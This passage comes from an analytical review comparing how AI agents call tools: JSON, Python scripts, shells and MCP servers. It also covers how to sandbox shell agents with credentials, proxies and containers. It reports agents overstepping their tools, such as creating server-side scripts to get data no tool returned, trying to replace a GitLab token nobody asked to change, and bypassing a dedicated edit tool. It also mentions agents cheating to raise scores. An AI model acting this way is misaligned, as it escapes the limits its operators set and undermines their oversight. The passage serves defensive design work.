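With the descriptions, scripts beat JSON by 13.4, 2.5 and 19.3 points, although Gemma's gain could be chance. This is the best evidence against the idea that notation hardly matters, and Rai registered the comparison before running it. Without the descriptions, however, Gemma and Nemotron scored about 20 points lower with scripts than with JSON. The models knew Python equally well in both versions, so familiarity can't explain the difference. Missing information of this kind could also have caused some of the failures in the Microsoft study.

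With scripts, unlike JSON calls, the agent also didn't have to read all 42 tool descriptions, and intermediate results stayed out of its input, which cut token use by 70% to 90%. In another comparison, a small model first picked a few relevant tools for both kinds of agent. The agents that wrote scripts still succeeded 7 to 16 percentage points more often, but they could also search the full catalogue if a script failed. The 119 tasks came from only 21 templates. After Rai accounted for that, scripts had a clear advantage in this comparison only with Qwen, on a measure that combined success, token use and time.

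Scripts may help with multi-step tasks because they can pass data from one tool to the next. A model trained equally on Python and JSON would still get this benefit.

### Writing the same call in JSON and Python

A more direct test of familiarity is to have models write the same simple call in different notations, so that code gains no advantage from handling loops and intermediate results. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (February 2024), which introduced CodeAct, describes an early experiment in which models wrote one tool call as a Python function call, a JSON object or a line of text in a set format. The researchers expected Python to do best because the models' training included so much code, and they used accuracy to measure how familiar each format was. For most models, Python was at least as accurate as the alternatives. But models have had much more practice with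 tool calls since then.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the consulting firm PwC, compared two ways for a model to call functions: ordinary JSON tool calls and a single Python script. It tested 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026 on 309 questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls. One question asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 and a height of 5, and the model has to call the right function with those numbers. The functions didn't calculate anything and only returned the arguments they received.

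Python did at least as well as JSON for 11 of the 14 models, yet its average was slightly lower, because the other three did very badly with it:

| Models | JSON | Python |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini | 81.0% | 57.4% |
| The other 11 | 78.0% | 82.3% |

Those three models wrote the two characters `\n` where their scripts needed real line breaks, although the prompt included a warning against this. Any script longer than one line failed with a syntax error. This escaping error lowered the models' scores by more than 20 points on average. They presumably knew how to write Python with line breaks, since all but the shortest Python programs have them, but they lacked skill at delivering a script through this interface.

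Patel and colleagues conclude that success with Python depends on a model's generation. That fits GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, among the oldest models in the study, but not GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5-nano, a smaller model that doesn't make the mistake. All five Claude models did at least as well with Python, and two GPT-5.6 models improved by 10.6 points. The modest gain of about four points for the 11 models may reflect their familiarity with Python, but most of the individual differences are within the margin of error.

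In a side test, Python had a clearer advantage when a task needed many independent calls. Claude Sonnet 5 made all the required JSON calls when a task needed up to 70, but always left some out when it needed 100. With Python, it made all 100. This advantage comes from loops, which a model writes once however many calls they make. GPT-5.6 Sol made 100 calls in JSON, so the failure isn't a general limit of JSON.

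The side tests had only 31 to 52 questions each, so their results for single models are rough. In one test, the models had to feed the result of one call into the next, but the functions only repeated their arguments, so the models had to work out the intermediate results themselves. The PwC study therefore doesn't cover the difficulty that Rai found so important.

### Broad access through a JSON tool

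The other change is to keep JSON and widen the agent's access. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tried this at ServiceNow, which makes software for managing companies' internal services. Their 729 tasks involved ServiceNow's own platform, the software-development platform GitLab, and ERPNext, which handles things like invoices and stock. They first compared agents that used existing MCP servers, a web browser or a terminal, all without documentation.

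One task was to order an iPad Pro. The agent with MCP tools found the iPad in the company's catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket and failed the task. The terminal agent sent its requests directly to ServiceNow's API, the interface that lets other programs use the system. It made several mistakes with quotation marks and addresses, then wrote its request to a file, tried other addresses and completed the order.

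A terminal differs from a set of MCP tools in both notation and breadth, so this comparison can't separate them. Bechard and colleagues therefore built a fourth agent with a single JSON tool, `api_call`, which can send any request to the system's API. If the shop had such a tool, the refund for the broken lamp might look like this:

```json
{"name": "api_call", "arguments": {"method": "POST", "path": "/refunds",
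  "body": {"order_id": 1042, "amount": 40}}}
```

The agent had no shell and no files, and it couldn't write programs. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Interface | ServiceNow | GitLab | ERPNext | All 729 tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP tools | 11.5% | 45.2% | 55.6% | 32.9% | $0.51 |
| Browser | 72.4% | 82.9% | 61.8% | 72.2% | $3.29 |
| Terminal | 73.6% | 76.5% | 67.6% | 72.7% | $0.56 |
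| One JSON tool for any API request | 72.6% | 80.8% | 68.1% | 73.5% | $0.15 |

The JSON tool did as well as the terminal and cost about a quarter as much. The result was similar with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.2% with the MCP tools, 78.7% with the terminal and 79.2% with the JSON tool. Bechard and colleagues conclude that most of the terminal's advantage over MCP tools came from flexible access to the API.

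This is less surprising given how the terminal agent used its shell. On the ServiceNow tasks, 97.3% of its calls ran `curl` to send an API request, which is why Bechard and colleagues think companies should control the agent's credentials instead of its commands. An agent that mostly uses bash to send requests loses little when it gets a JSON tool that does the same. The JSON tool may even prevent some errors. When terminal agents could keep notes between tasks, they repeatedly wrote warnings against putting JSON directly into a `curl` command, because the quotation marks caused errors.

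The MCP tools did so badly partly because many tasks were impossible with them. On ServiceNow, this was true of 210 of the 330 tasks, including every order from the catalogue. Bechard and colleagues therefore also compared the agents on the 444 tasks that they judged possible with every interface in the original comparison:

| Model | MCP tools | Terminal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 72.7% | 21.1 points |
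| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.0% | 78.8% | 18.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 75.2% | 15.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 78.3% | 21.5 points |

For Sonnet, removing the impossible tasks roughly halved the gap. Familiarity with code may not explain all of the rest, because Bechard and colleagues found that the tools were still too restrictive for some of the remaining tasks. For example, a tool for creating an incident report may accept only a handful of fields when the API accepts dozens. If a task needs one of the missing fields, the agent can't complete it, even though it has a tool for creating incident reports.

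These results provide little evidence about the best possible catalogue, because Bechard and colleagues used popular open-source MCP servers unmodified, to test agents with tools that companies could actually install. The number of tools mattered less than how general they were. The agents came closest to matching the terminal on ERPNext, which had only seven tools, most of which could work with any kind of record. They did worst on ServiceNow, which had 83 narrow tools.

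The tasks may also favour the JSON tool over the terminal. Most involved a single system and needed only a few API requests. A shell might do better on larger jobs, because an agent could update hundreds of records in one loop, or save a large response to a file and extract the part it needs. The JSON tool would need a separate call for each record, and the model would have to read every response in full.

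### The four combinations

Notation and breadth give four combinations. The Microsoft study covers three, and the ServiceNow study covers a different three. The table shows how many points each interface gained or lost compared with typed JSON tools in the same study. For Microsoft, the first number is for TheAgentCompany and the second is for APEX-Agents. The ServiceNow numbers are for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all 729 tasks.

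| | Limited to a catalogue | Broad access |
|---|---|---|
| **JSON** | Typed tools: the baseline in both studies | One tool for any API request: +40.6 (ServiceNow) |
| **Code** | Programmatic tool calling: +3.5 and −1.5 (Microsoft) | Bash or a terminal: +24.6 and +6.2 (Microsoft), +39.8 (ServiceNow) |

The cells come from studies with different tasks, models and catalogues, so +40.6 and +24.6 are not comparable. But both studies move from typed tools to a shell, and they change notation and access in opposite orders. In the Microsoft study, changing the notation made little difference, and broadening access then added 21.2 and 7.7 points. In the ServiceNow study, broadening access added 40.6 points, and changing the notation then subtracted 0.8. In both, nearly all of the improvement came with the broader access.

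Yang and colleagues provide a partial check on the right-hand column, since access hardly varied between their three sets of tools. Average pass rates were nearly equal. If a task counts as solved when at least two of three attempts succeed, the three sets also led to the same outcome on 91% to 99% of tasks, depending on the agent and the type of task. The similar averages therefore don't hide many tasks that could be solved with one set of tools but not another.

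The evidence on the left-hand column is less consistent. The Microsoft and PwC studies found little average difference between JSON and Python, but Rai found gains of up to 19 points when the agent knew what its tools returned. With better descriptions, programmatic tool calling might have closed more of the gap in Microsoft's study, but it could not have closed all of it, because a program cannot use an operation that is missing from its catalogue.

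Broader access helps to the extent that the catalogue lacks something the agent needs, which is why the gain was so large with ServiceNow's MCP servers. An agent that only looks up orders and issues refunds would gain little from a shell if its catalogue did both well. Broader access can also let an agent raise its score by cheating, as some did while the Microsoft team was preparing its experiments.

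A better experiment would test the same models on the same tasks in all four cells. It would need a catalogue that covers every task, complete descriptions of what each tool returns, and a general JSON tool with the same access as the shell. Until someone runs it, the table is good evidence that breadth explains most of the shell's advantage in office and business software, but it can't show exactly how much.

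### Familiar names

Familiarity can matter even if the choice between JSON and code doesn't. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) changed the names of tools and their arguments but kept the descriptions, functions and notation the same, so breadth of access can't explain any improvement. Their method, PA-Tool, searches for names that are already familiar to a particular model.

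It does this with a measure called peakedness. The researchers give the model a tool's description and ask it to suggest a name many times, with some randomness. For each suggestion, they count how many others are nearly the same. Two names are nearly the same if the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other is no more than 20% of the length of the longest suggestion. They choose the name with the highest count.

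Suppose the shop's refund tool had the obscure name `txn_rev`, and a model suggested five names for it. The longest has 15 characters, so names count as similar if they are at most three changes apart:

| Suggestion | Similar suggestions | Peakedness |
|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund` | the other `issue_refund` | 1 |
| `issue_refund` | the other `issue_refund` | 1 |
| `refund_order` | `refund_orders`, `refund_an_order` | 2 |
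| `refund_orders` | `refund_order` | 1 |
| `refund_an_order` | `refund_order` | 1 |

PA-Tool would rename the tool `refund_order`, even though the model suggested `issue_refund` more often, because more of the suggestions are similar to `refund_order`. In practice, Lee and colleagues used 32 suggestions for each name. This measure, called peakedness, comes from research on detecting whether a model has already seen a test's questions, since models tend to give nearly identical answers about things they have seen many times. To check that peakedness reflects familiarity, Lee and colleagues trained four models repeatedly on the same tool descriptions, and it rose with training in all four.

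The method often helped in tests, which mainly used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool in 68.6% of cases on one benchmark, up from 58.1%. On another, it invented plausible but nonexistent tools 80% less often. The familiarity view would predict this drop, because the model had been falling back on names it learned in training. However, a few results got worse, and the gains were small on complete customer-service tasks, where the same model improved only from 9.7% to 11.1%.

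The new names were also better. For example, PA-Tool renamed a tool called `Figlet` to `ascii_converter`. When three people with software experience compared the old and new names, they preferred the new one in about half of their judgements and the old one in a tenth. Lee and colleagues also had two people rename the tools by hand. On the benchmark where they tried this, the human names improved Llama 3.1 8B's performance about four fifths as much as PA-Tool's names did. Much of the benefit may therefore come from clear names, which would help any reader, and less from names that match one model's training.

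The effect was smaller on average for larger models. Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, though GPT-4.1-mini improved from 72.2% to 84.3% on tasks that required several tools. Constrained decoding can also stop a model from inventing names. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on one benchmark from 49.5% to 78.1%, compared with 55.2% for PA-Tool, but did less well on the other. So a harness can correct some of the mistakes that unfamiliar names cause, without changing the names or the model.

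### Familiar services

Broad access is useful only if the model knows what to do with it. An agent given the `api_call` tool isn't told that GitLab has a request for creating a project, or which fields an ERPNext invoice needs. ServiceNow's agents had to remember such things from training or discover them by trial and error, whether they used JSON or a shell. Bechard and colleagues explain their results partly by training, saying that code and API calls are "close to the modality LLMs are most heavily trained on". Their results do little to support this claim about code, but it may well be right about the APIs.

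The notes that agents kept between tasks suggest that familiarity plays a part. Agents using Sonnet 4.6 wrote only two files about GitLab, whose API is widely used and well documented, and the notes raised their success rate by 1.6 points. They wrote 25 files about ERPNext, a less common system, and gained 5.3 points. In one of these, an agent recorded that the setting `so_required` does the opposite of what its name suggests, so turning it on allows invoices without a sales order. The agents worked through each system's tasks once, in a fixed order, so the exact gains are uncertain.

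Official documentation raised Sonnet's success rate by 4.7 points on ERPNext but lowered it by 6.3 points on ServiceNow. The drop could mean that Sonnet had already learned ServiceNow's API in training, but ServiceNow's documentation was also less useful because it mostly explained how people should use the website. Documentation made almost no difference for Opus 4.6 on ERPNext, perhaps because the stronger model had learned more about the system in training or was better at working it out.

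Weaker models lost more when they had to work out how to use an API themselves. Two smaller open-weight models scored 31 and 23 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro with a terminal, but only 14 and 5 points below it with MCP tools. Scores had less room to fall with MCP tools, since even Gemini scored only 37.1% with them. But Bechard and colleagues also point out that a tool catalogue saves a weak model from having to discover the right requests. The smaller models still did better with the terminal overall.

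A private service is harder to use through a shell. The shop's own refund system is not in any model's training data, so an agent with a shell would have to learn how it works by finding documentation, reading the code or experimenting with requests that move real money. A typed tool named `refund`, with a clear description, gives the agent that information in advance.

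## Whether training can make any interface familiar

Companies decide what their models practise in post-training. A model's preference for bash may therefore result from its maker's earlier decision, and the maker could give the next model just as much practice with typed tools. Someone who holds this view can accept most of the familiarity argument but deny that it should determine how people build agents in future.

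There is good evidence that training can make a model skilled with an interface that was rare in its pretraining data. It is much less clear that the skill transfers to other people's tools, and most developers need that transfer.

### Invented fields in an edit tool

Ronacher came across some of the best evidence by accident in July 2026, while investigating a fault in the coding agent Pi. Pi's edit tool takes the name of a file and a list of replacements, so the model can change several passages in one call:

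```json
{
  "path": "orders.py",
  "edits": [
    {"oldText": "limit = 50", "newText": "limit = 100"}
  ]
}
```

Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that aren't in the schema, such as `requireUnique`, `matchCase` or `oldText2`. Pi rejected these calls and prompted the model to retry. The edits themselves were usually correct, and in the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct byte for byte. None of the older Claude models had this problem, so the newer models were worse at using this tool.

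The error depended heavily on the preceding conversation. Ronacher could not reproduce it with a fresh request to edit a file. But when Ronacher continued a recorded session from another user, which included a lot of earlier work, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation halved the failure rate. The 20% comes from one session that was already known to show the problem, so it is weak evidence of how often the error happens in general. The OpenAI Codex models that Ronacher tried did not make the error.

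### Practice in a forgiving harness

Ronacher suspects that training is the cause. Claude Code has a simpler edit tool, which takes a file path, an old string, a new string and an optional `replace_all` setting. Anthropic probably now trains its models in Claude Code or something very similar. Ronacher looked through Claude Code's program and found that it tolerates many mistakes. It accepts several names for the same argument, repairs broken characters and silently drops fields it doesn't recognise.

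Suppose the model adds a pointless field to a call during reinforcement learning. The harness ignores the field and makes the edit, the task succeeds, and the model gets its full reward. Nothing in training discourages the extra field, and the reward could even reinforce it slightly.

The hypothesis would also explain why the invented names vary so much. The model may have learned from Claude Code that an edit can end with one more optional field. Pi's schema has no such field, so the model has no learned name for it and produces a different plausible one each time.

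Outsiders can't check any of this, because Claude Code's source and Anthropic's training environments are closed. The older models had the same schema and did not fail, so some change in training probably matters, but that doesn't show that the harness's tolerance was responsible. The extra fields appear at a difficult point, just after the model has written a long passage of escaped file text inside nested JSON, and the newer models might be worse at this for another reason. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, one in a harness that drops unknown fields and one in a harness that rejects them.

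If the hypothesis is right, it weakens the familiarity argument for shells, because the habit came from practice with a typed tool rather than from published code. Similarly, the smallest Nemotron model in Fan and colleagues' study kept calling file tools it no longer had.

But the finding also suggests that training may not make every interface familiar, because practice with one edit tool seems to have made a slightly different one harder to use. Ronacher had expected models to become steadily more adaptable, since Opus 4.5 worked exceptionally well with other edit tools. He now fears that a stronger habit will make a model "fight you harder". PwC's uneven results across model generations also suggest that progress isn't automatic.

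### How constrained decoding removes the error

The invented fields disappeared when Ronacher turned on strict mode, an Anthropic setting that requires tool calls to match their schema. Ronacher presumes that this mode uses constrained decoding.

A model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the server picks one according to those probabilities. Constrained decoding changes how the server picks:

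1. Before the call begins, the server turns the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules that describes every valid call.
2. At each step, it uses the text so far to work out which tokens the grammar allows next.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%, and picks from those.

With Pi's schema, each edit begins with an opening brace, and the grammar then allows only the field names `oldText` and `newText`. The model can't write `in_file` there, even if it assigns it a high probability. The grammar allows almost anything inside a field's quoted value, because the schema only requires text.

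The invented fields start where `newText` ends. If `oldText` is already there, the edit is complete, and the only valid continuation is a closing brace. Suppose the model gives the brace a probability of 80% and a comma 20%:

| Next token | Model's probability | Probability after the check |
|---|---|---|
| `}` (ends the edit) | 80% | 100% |
| `,` (starts another field) | 20% | 0% |

The check makes the server always pick the brace. Without it, the server picks the comma in one call out of five, and the model then has to add a made-up field. If the model had written only `newText`, the grammar would require the comma, because `oldText` would still be missing.

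Constrained decoding guarantees only the form of a call. The model can still name the wrong file, or refund $4,000 instead of $40, since both amounts are numbers. In strict mode, Anthropic also limits how complicated a developer's tool definitions can be and refuses requests that exceed the limit. Ronacher thinks this may be why Claude Code itself doesn't use strict mode. Forcing a model away from the text it would have written can also reduce the quality of its output. Ronacher used to be more sceptical of the method for that reason, but has viewed it much more favourably since this bug.

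Even with those limits, the method weakens the case for familiar notation. If the server guarantees that a call has the right fields, the model doesn't need practice with that exact format, though it still has to pick the right tool and values.

### OpenAI's patch format

OpenAI trains its models on particular edit formats openly. In 2025, OpenAI announced that it had specifically trained GPT-4.1 to follow diff formats more reliably, so that the model could write only the changed lines of a file and not the whole file again. Its later coding models learned a format called V4A, which they use through a tool named `apply_patch`. The main part of a change to the shop's refund limit would look like this:

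```text
 def refund(order_id, amount):
-    limit = 50
+    limit = 100
     check(amount, limit)
```

The harness removes the line with the minus sign and inserts the line with the plus sign, using the unmarked lines to find the place in the file. OpenAI says the tool can also create and delete files, and that the harness should explain any failure, such as a missing file, so the model can recover.

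*Codex Models in Third-Party Harnesses* (2026), a guide for developers who use OpenAI's models in their own agents, quotes OpenAI's recommendation to copy its `apply_patch` tool exactly because the model "has been trained to excel at this diff format". When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it also told developers of coding agents to switch to its version of the tool. In its advice on moving to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI calls such changes to an agent's tools "a major lever" for performance but doesn't say how much performance improves.

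V4A closely resembles the diffs in public code, which models have seen in huge numbers. OpenAI still trained models on the format, and it tells developers to use the exact version from training. This suggests that pretraining gave the models a rough knowledge of diffs and that post-training made the models reliable at using them.

Training a model on a tool doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex's source code, contains a developer's note about three test tasks in which Codex made an estimated 22% of its file edits by other means, such as Python scripts. The developer changed the prompt to prevent this. The estimate is rough because, according to the note, it was hard to find every way the model had edited a file. But it fits Schmid's observation that coding agents bypass their dedicated file tools.

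### Practice with thousands of tools

OpenAI can train its models on `apply_patch` because it knows they will use the tool, but no AI company will train a model on the shop's `refund` tool. To prepare models for tools like that, companies train them on many different tools, hoping they learn to work from any clear schema.

The technical report on Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, describes one way to train a model to use many different tools. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real MCP tools from GitHub and used language models to generate over 20,000 more, for areas such as financial trading and robot control. It then created thousands of simulated agents with different combinations of tools and wrote tasks for them, each with criteria for success. In each attempt, one model played the user and a simulator produced the tools' results. Another model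 judged the attempts, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones for training. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, reported in December 2025 that it had generated over 1,800 environments and 85,000 tasks to train its V3.2 model as an agent.

In 2025, Cloudflare attributed the weakness of tool calls to models having been trained on only a small and contrived set of them. It is now hard to call that set small for models trained like this, particularly since reinforcement learning in terminals usually runs through tool calls too. "Contrived" is still a fair description, because language models invented most of Moonshot's tools and many of the services were simulated. Ronacher's finding also shows why variety matters. A model trained on thousands of schemas should be less likely to treat every edit tool as if it were Claude Code's, though neither company's report tests this.

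### Developers who changed their minds about MCP

Some prominent supporters of shells became more favourable to typed tools in 2026. The best-known is Thariq Shihipar, who worked on Claude Code until leaving Anthropic in October (EconoTimes, *Thariq Says He Left Anthropic After More Than a Year*, 2026). Shihipar had earlier argued for bash, but wrote on X in mid-September that MCP now seemed better than command-line programs for many integrations, and admitted this was unexpected.

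*MCPはなぜ復権したのか* (Hiraoku, 2026), a Japanese article about why MCP came back into favour, summarises Shihipar's reasons. One is that models have become better at calling tools, as training would make them. The others concern engineering. Harnesses can now load a tool's description only when the model needs it, so a long catalogue no longer fills the model's input. A July 2026 revision of MCP removed the opening exchange and the sessions that servers had to keep track of, so the work is easier to spread over many machines. For filtering data, which is easy in a shell, Shihipar suggests giving the tool an argument such as `query`.

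Hiraoku adds a reason unrelated to models. A programmer's own computer already has command-line programs installed and logged in, but if the agent runs in the cloud, somebody has to install those programs there and keep them up to date. With a remote MCP server, whoever runs the service does that work. Shihipar's change of mind is therefore only partly evidence about training, and it is one informed person's judgement rather than a measurement.

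Ronacher's position also changed, but only somewhat. In 2025, he wrote that MCP as it then existed "will always be harder to use than writing code". A year later Pi adopted MCP, but through Codemode, so the model still calls MCP tools by writing programs. Earendil says the biggest problem with MCP is still that its tools are hard to combine.

### Agents that chose MCP over a command line

CircleCI, whose service automatically builds and tests software, found that an agent may avoid the command line even when its instructions say to use it. The company had built a command that collects everything an agent needs to diagnose a failed test run, and a button that copied a prompt telling the agent to run that command. CircleCI recorded more clicks on the button than uses of the command.

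Sandoval (2026) investigated this with Claude Sonnet 5 in *When MCP is present, it always wins*. The agent received a link to a failed run and had to find out what went wrong. Sandoval varied what the agent could use (CircleCI's command-line program, its MCP tools, direct access to its API, or some combination) and whether the prompt left the choice open or required the command line. The agent attempted the task 27 times in each of ten conditions.

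When MCP tools were available, the agent almost always used them, even when the prompt told it to use the command line. Without them, it mostly sent requests directly to the API instead of using CircleCI's program.

When Sandoval then asked the agent to justify its choices, it replied that the API returned structured data and avoided an interactive login. But CircleCI's program was already logged in and could return structured data too. After Sandoval added these facts and some example commands to the prompt, the share of sessions that used the program rose from 0% to 100%. The agent still preferred MCP tools when they were available.

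This is good evidence against any general claim that models prefer shells. It doesn't show that MCP is better, because Sandoval recorded which tool the agent chose, not how accurate its diagnoses were. It also doesn't show that training caused the preference. Sandoval attributes the preference to the prompt, which gives the agent a full definition of each MCP tool but only a prose description of the command-line program. The agent's explanations of its choices may not give the real causes either.

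One of the results even fits the familiarity view. The agent had to choose between `curl`, a standard way to send web requests that is very common in its training data, and a company's own program with a new command. It chose `curl`. Training may lead models to prefer `curl` without leading them to prefer every program that runs in a shell.

Codex bypassed the typed tool `apply_patch` to make some edits with code, while an agent in CircleCI's results bypassed a command-line program to use typed tools. These cases suggest that whether an agent prefers bash depends on the model, the job and what the prompt explains.

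### What tool training can't easily replace

A defender of shells can reply that pretraining on code is still far larger than any training on tools. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens in pretraining, and its examples of tool use must have added very little to that. *mcp is dead long live mcp* (2026) argues that models have seen so many examples of `git`, `curl`, `jq` and `grep` that they can often use them correctly on the first try, without a schema or instructions taking up space in the input.

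The difference in size matters less for notation than it seems to. Santillana's smaller model learned to write tool calls from very few examples, and constrained decoding can guarantee the form of a call without any training. If Ronacher is right about Claude, comparatively short post-training can also produce a habit strong enough to override the schema in the prompt.

The reply is much stronger when applied to knowledge of what programs do. People have spent decades publishing questions, error messages and explanations about `git`, and it would be very hard for a company to generate an equally rich record for a new tool. But that knowledge doesn't depend on bash notation, and *mcp is dead long live mcp* grants that a company's own APIs lack the advantage of well-known commands.

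Training can probably make almost any notation familiar, but it can't easily make a model an expert on any given service. A shell comes with hundreds of programs that models already know, and that advantage would be the hardest to match by training models on another interface.

### Who can retrain a model

Most people who build agents also can't retrain the model. An online shop that uses Claude or GPT through an API has to accept the model's existing habits, even if the company that made it could have trained it differently.

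Anthropic and OpenAI could train models with many differently shaped edit tools and penalise invented fields. They could also give models extensive practice with interfaces that are easy to check, so that choosing a safe design sacrifices less performance. Familiarity is therefore a weak reason for a company that trains models to defend a shell. But these companies also sell coding agents and have a commercial reason to train their models for those products first. Ronacher warns that the more training happens inside one dominant harness, the more every other harness will inherit its quirks.

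Developers who use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have more freedom to train a model on their own interface. Santillana's short run of extra training shows that teaching a very small model a set of tools can be cheap. Training a larger model would cost more, and the developer would need realistic tasks and reliable ways to check the results, and would have to repeat the work with each new model.

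Everyone else can adapt the tools to the model. Commenting on Ronacher's finding, the programmer Simon Willison asks whether an independent coding agent should now include several edit tools and use whichever suits the model the user has selected. That would mean search and replace for Claude and patches for OpenAI's models. Developers can also turn on strict mode, or explain a tool more fully in the prompt, as Sandoval did.

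Bash has an advantage for developers who expect to switch between models, because it stays the same while the companies' edit tools differ. This holds whether models learned bash from public code or from reinforcement learning, as long as every major company keeps training on it. The advantage matters less for simple tools. Ronacher found that Claude invented fields in a nested list after long stretches of escaped text, which gives the shop little reason to expect the same trouble from a `refund` tool that takes two numbers.

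## Whether a shell can be made safe from outside

A developer can give an agent a shell and still limit the damage it can do. The safety view favours typed tools because they leave dangerous actions out of the agent's catalogue. A shell lets the agent try any command, but the developer can run the shell on a machine where dangerous commands fail because the files aren't there, the network is closed or the account lacks permission. If these outside limits protect a company as well as a catalogue would, safety is no longer a reason to prefer typed tools.

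### Controlling the credential instead of the commands

Bechard and colleagues argue for outside limits in an appendix to their ServiceNow study. They accept that typed tools have advantages for permissions and auditing, but argue that a company can get most of the same protection at the boundary of the agent's environment. They regard the credential as "the meaningful control point". A credential is the key, password or token that a service uses to identify who is making a request and decide what to allow.

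Controlling which commands the agent can run works badly by comparison. If a company's list of permitted programs includes `curl` so that the agent can send requests, the agent can use it to send any request its credential allows. Removing `curl` from the list achieves little, because the agent can write a short script that sends the same request. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes a more careful version in Mistral Vibe, which analyses the structure of each bash command before running it and can restrict commands, files and web addresses. But the structure of a command such as `python fix.py` doesn't show what the script will do.

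Bechard and colleagues would instead combine four limits:

- a container without administrator rights, in which the agent can reach only its working folder
- network access to the platform the agent works on, and to nothing else
- an account with only the permissions the job needs, which should be read-only if the agent just looks things up
- a proxy, which is a program that forwards the agent's requests and adds the credential on the way

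With the proxy, the secret never enters the agent's environment, so an attacker can't trick the agent into revealing it. The company also gets a single place to log and refuse requests.

Willison (2026) released three working prototypes of a similar arrangement in *External sandboxes for coding agents*. The agent runs on the user's computer as usual, but its commands run on a separate Linux system that contains only the folders the user has chosen, each either read-only or writable. This system has no network access by default, but the user can permit particular hosts, which the agent reaches through a proxy that adds any secret keys. A set-up like this would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion by hiding the token from the agent and blocking its request to Railway.

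Willison's main reason for using a sandbox is that it "doesn't depend on any model's judgment", unlike a second model that reviews each command. A sandbox also spares users from approving every action.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) goes further and recommends that a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation, so that the agent has no lasting secret to leak. Permissions would also depend on the task. For example, an agent fixing a failing test wouldn't get permission to change the system that releases the software.

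The ServiceNow experiments don't show how well any of this works. The harness stored the login details where the agent could read them, and Bechard and colleagues ran no adversarial tasks, in which somebody tries to make the agent misbehave. They say their results don't establish that terminal agents are ready to work unsupervised on live systems.

### Agents that got around their tools

Bechard and colleagues also argue that a catalogue can give a false sense of security. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agents limited to MCP tools needed data that no tool could return. They got it by creating a "script include", a piece of code that ServiceNow stores and runs on its own server with the account's privileges. The catalogue hadn't prevented the action, and had made it harder to audit. A log entry would show that the agent had created a script, but an auditor would have to read the code to find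 out what it did.

This is good evidence that a company should limit the account even if its agents have only typed tools. It is weaker evidence against catalogues in general, because this one evidently included a tool for submitting arbitrary code, which a developer who takes the safety view would have left out. But a company can easily install a server with 83 ready-made tools without noticing that one of them is as broad as a shell.

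The study also checked how often agents changed things that nobody had asked them to change. Its ordinary tests looked only for the requested result, so an agent could pass even if it had also altered something else. Bechard and colleagues therefore went through every request that could change data, in 2,911 runs with a terminal and 2,914 with MCP tools:

| | Terminal | MCP tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the agent tried to change something | 73.0% | 47.4% |
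| Attempted changes per task | 3.30 | 1.23 |
| Attempts that the platform refused | 31% | 2% |
| Unrequested changes on tasks that asked only for information | 9 of 465 | 2 of 466 |
| Duplicates on tasks that asked for one new record | 2 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

The terminal agents made more attempts mainly because they retried failed requests. Unrequested changes and duplicates were rare with both interfaces, and the differences between the interfaces could be due to chance. In the clearest case, agents were asked for the token that gives access to a GitLab news feed, and those based on three of the four models tried to replace the token with a new one. A read-only account would have blocked these attempts.

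The audit is mildly reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but it covers only what the agents requested, not the final state of each system. An unwanted change in these tasks affected just one record, whereas in a real company it might lead to others. The audit included no adversarial tasks, so it provides no evidence about attacks.

### Which layer can enforce which rule

The online shop could try the same approach by replacing its agent's catalogue with a shell and setting stricter rules for the trial. It could lower the refund limit from $100 to $50 and require an employee to approve every refund. The last column of this table refers to a check that reads the contents of each request, either in the proxy or in the service that receives it.

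| Rule | Container | Network limits | Account permissions | Check on each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to other files on the machine | Yes | No | No | No |
| No contact with other hosts | Only by cutting off the network | Yes | No | Only in a proxy that carries all traffic |
| Order records are read-only | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No refund above $50 | No | No | Only if the service offers accounts with a spending limit | Yes |
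| An employee agrees to each refund | No | No | No | Yes |

The first three rules can be enforced without understanding what the agent is trying to do. If a file isn't in the container, no command can open it. If the network allows connections only to the shop's own services, a request to any other address fails, whichever program sends it. If the agent's database account can't change orders, the database returns an error whether the attempt comes from bash or Python.

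Malik, Talasu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents*, that the risks of a shell are "architectural" and that companies can't fix them without abandoning the shell. In one of their examples, an agent queries a live customer database from the command line and could delete its tables, while an MCP tool enforces read-only access. But the shell in that example logs in as an administrator, and a read-only account would block the same deletions. The whole comparison also assumes an unrestricted shell on the host machine. Their conclusion depends largely on that assumption, which defenders of outside limits reject.

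Malik and colleagues' point about cost is stronger. To keep 50 developers' agents apart, a company using shells would need a separate container or virtual machine for each developer, whereas one MCP server can apply different permissions to different people. They recommend shells for local development and MCP wherever an action crosses a trust boundary.

### Rules that depend on what a request means

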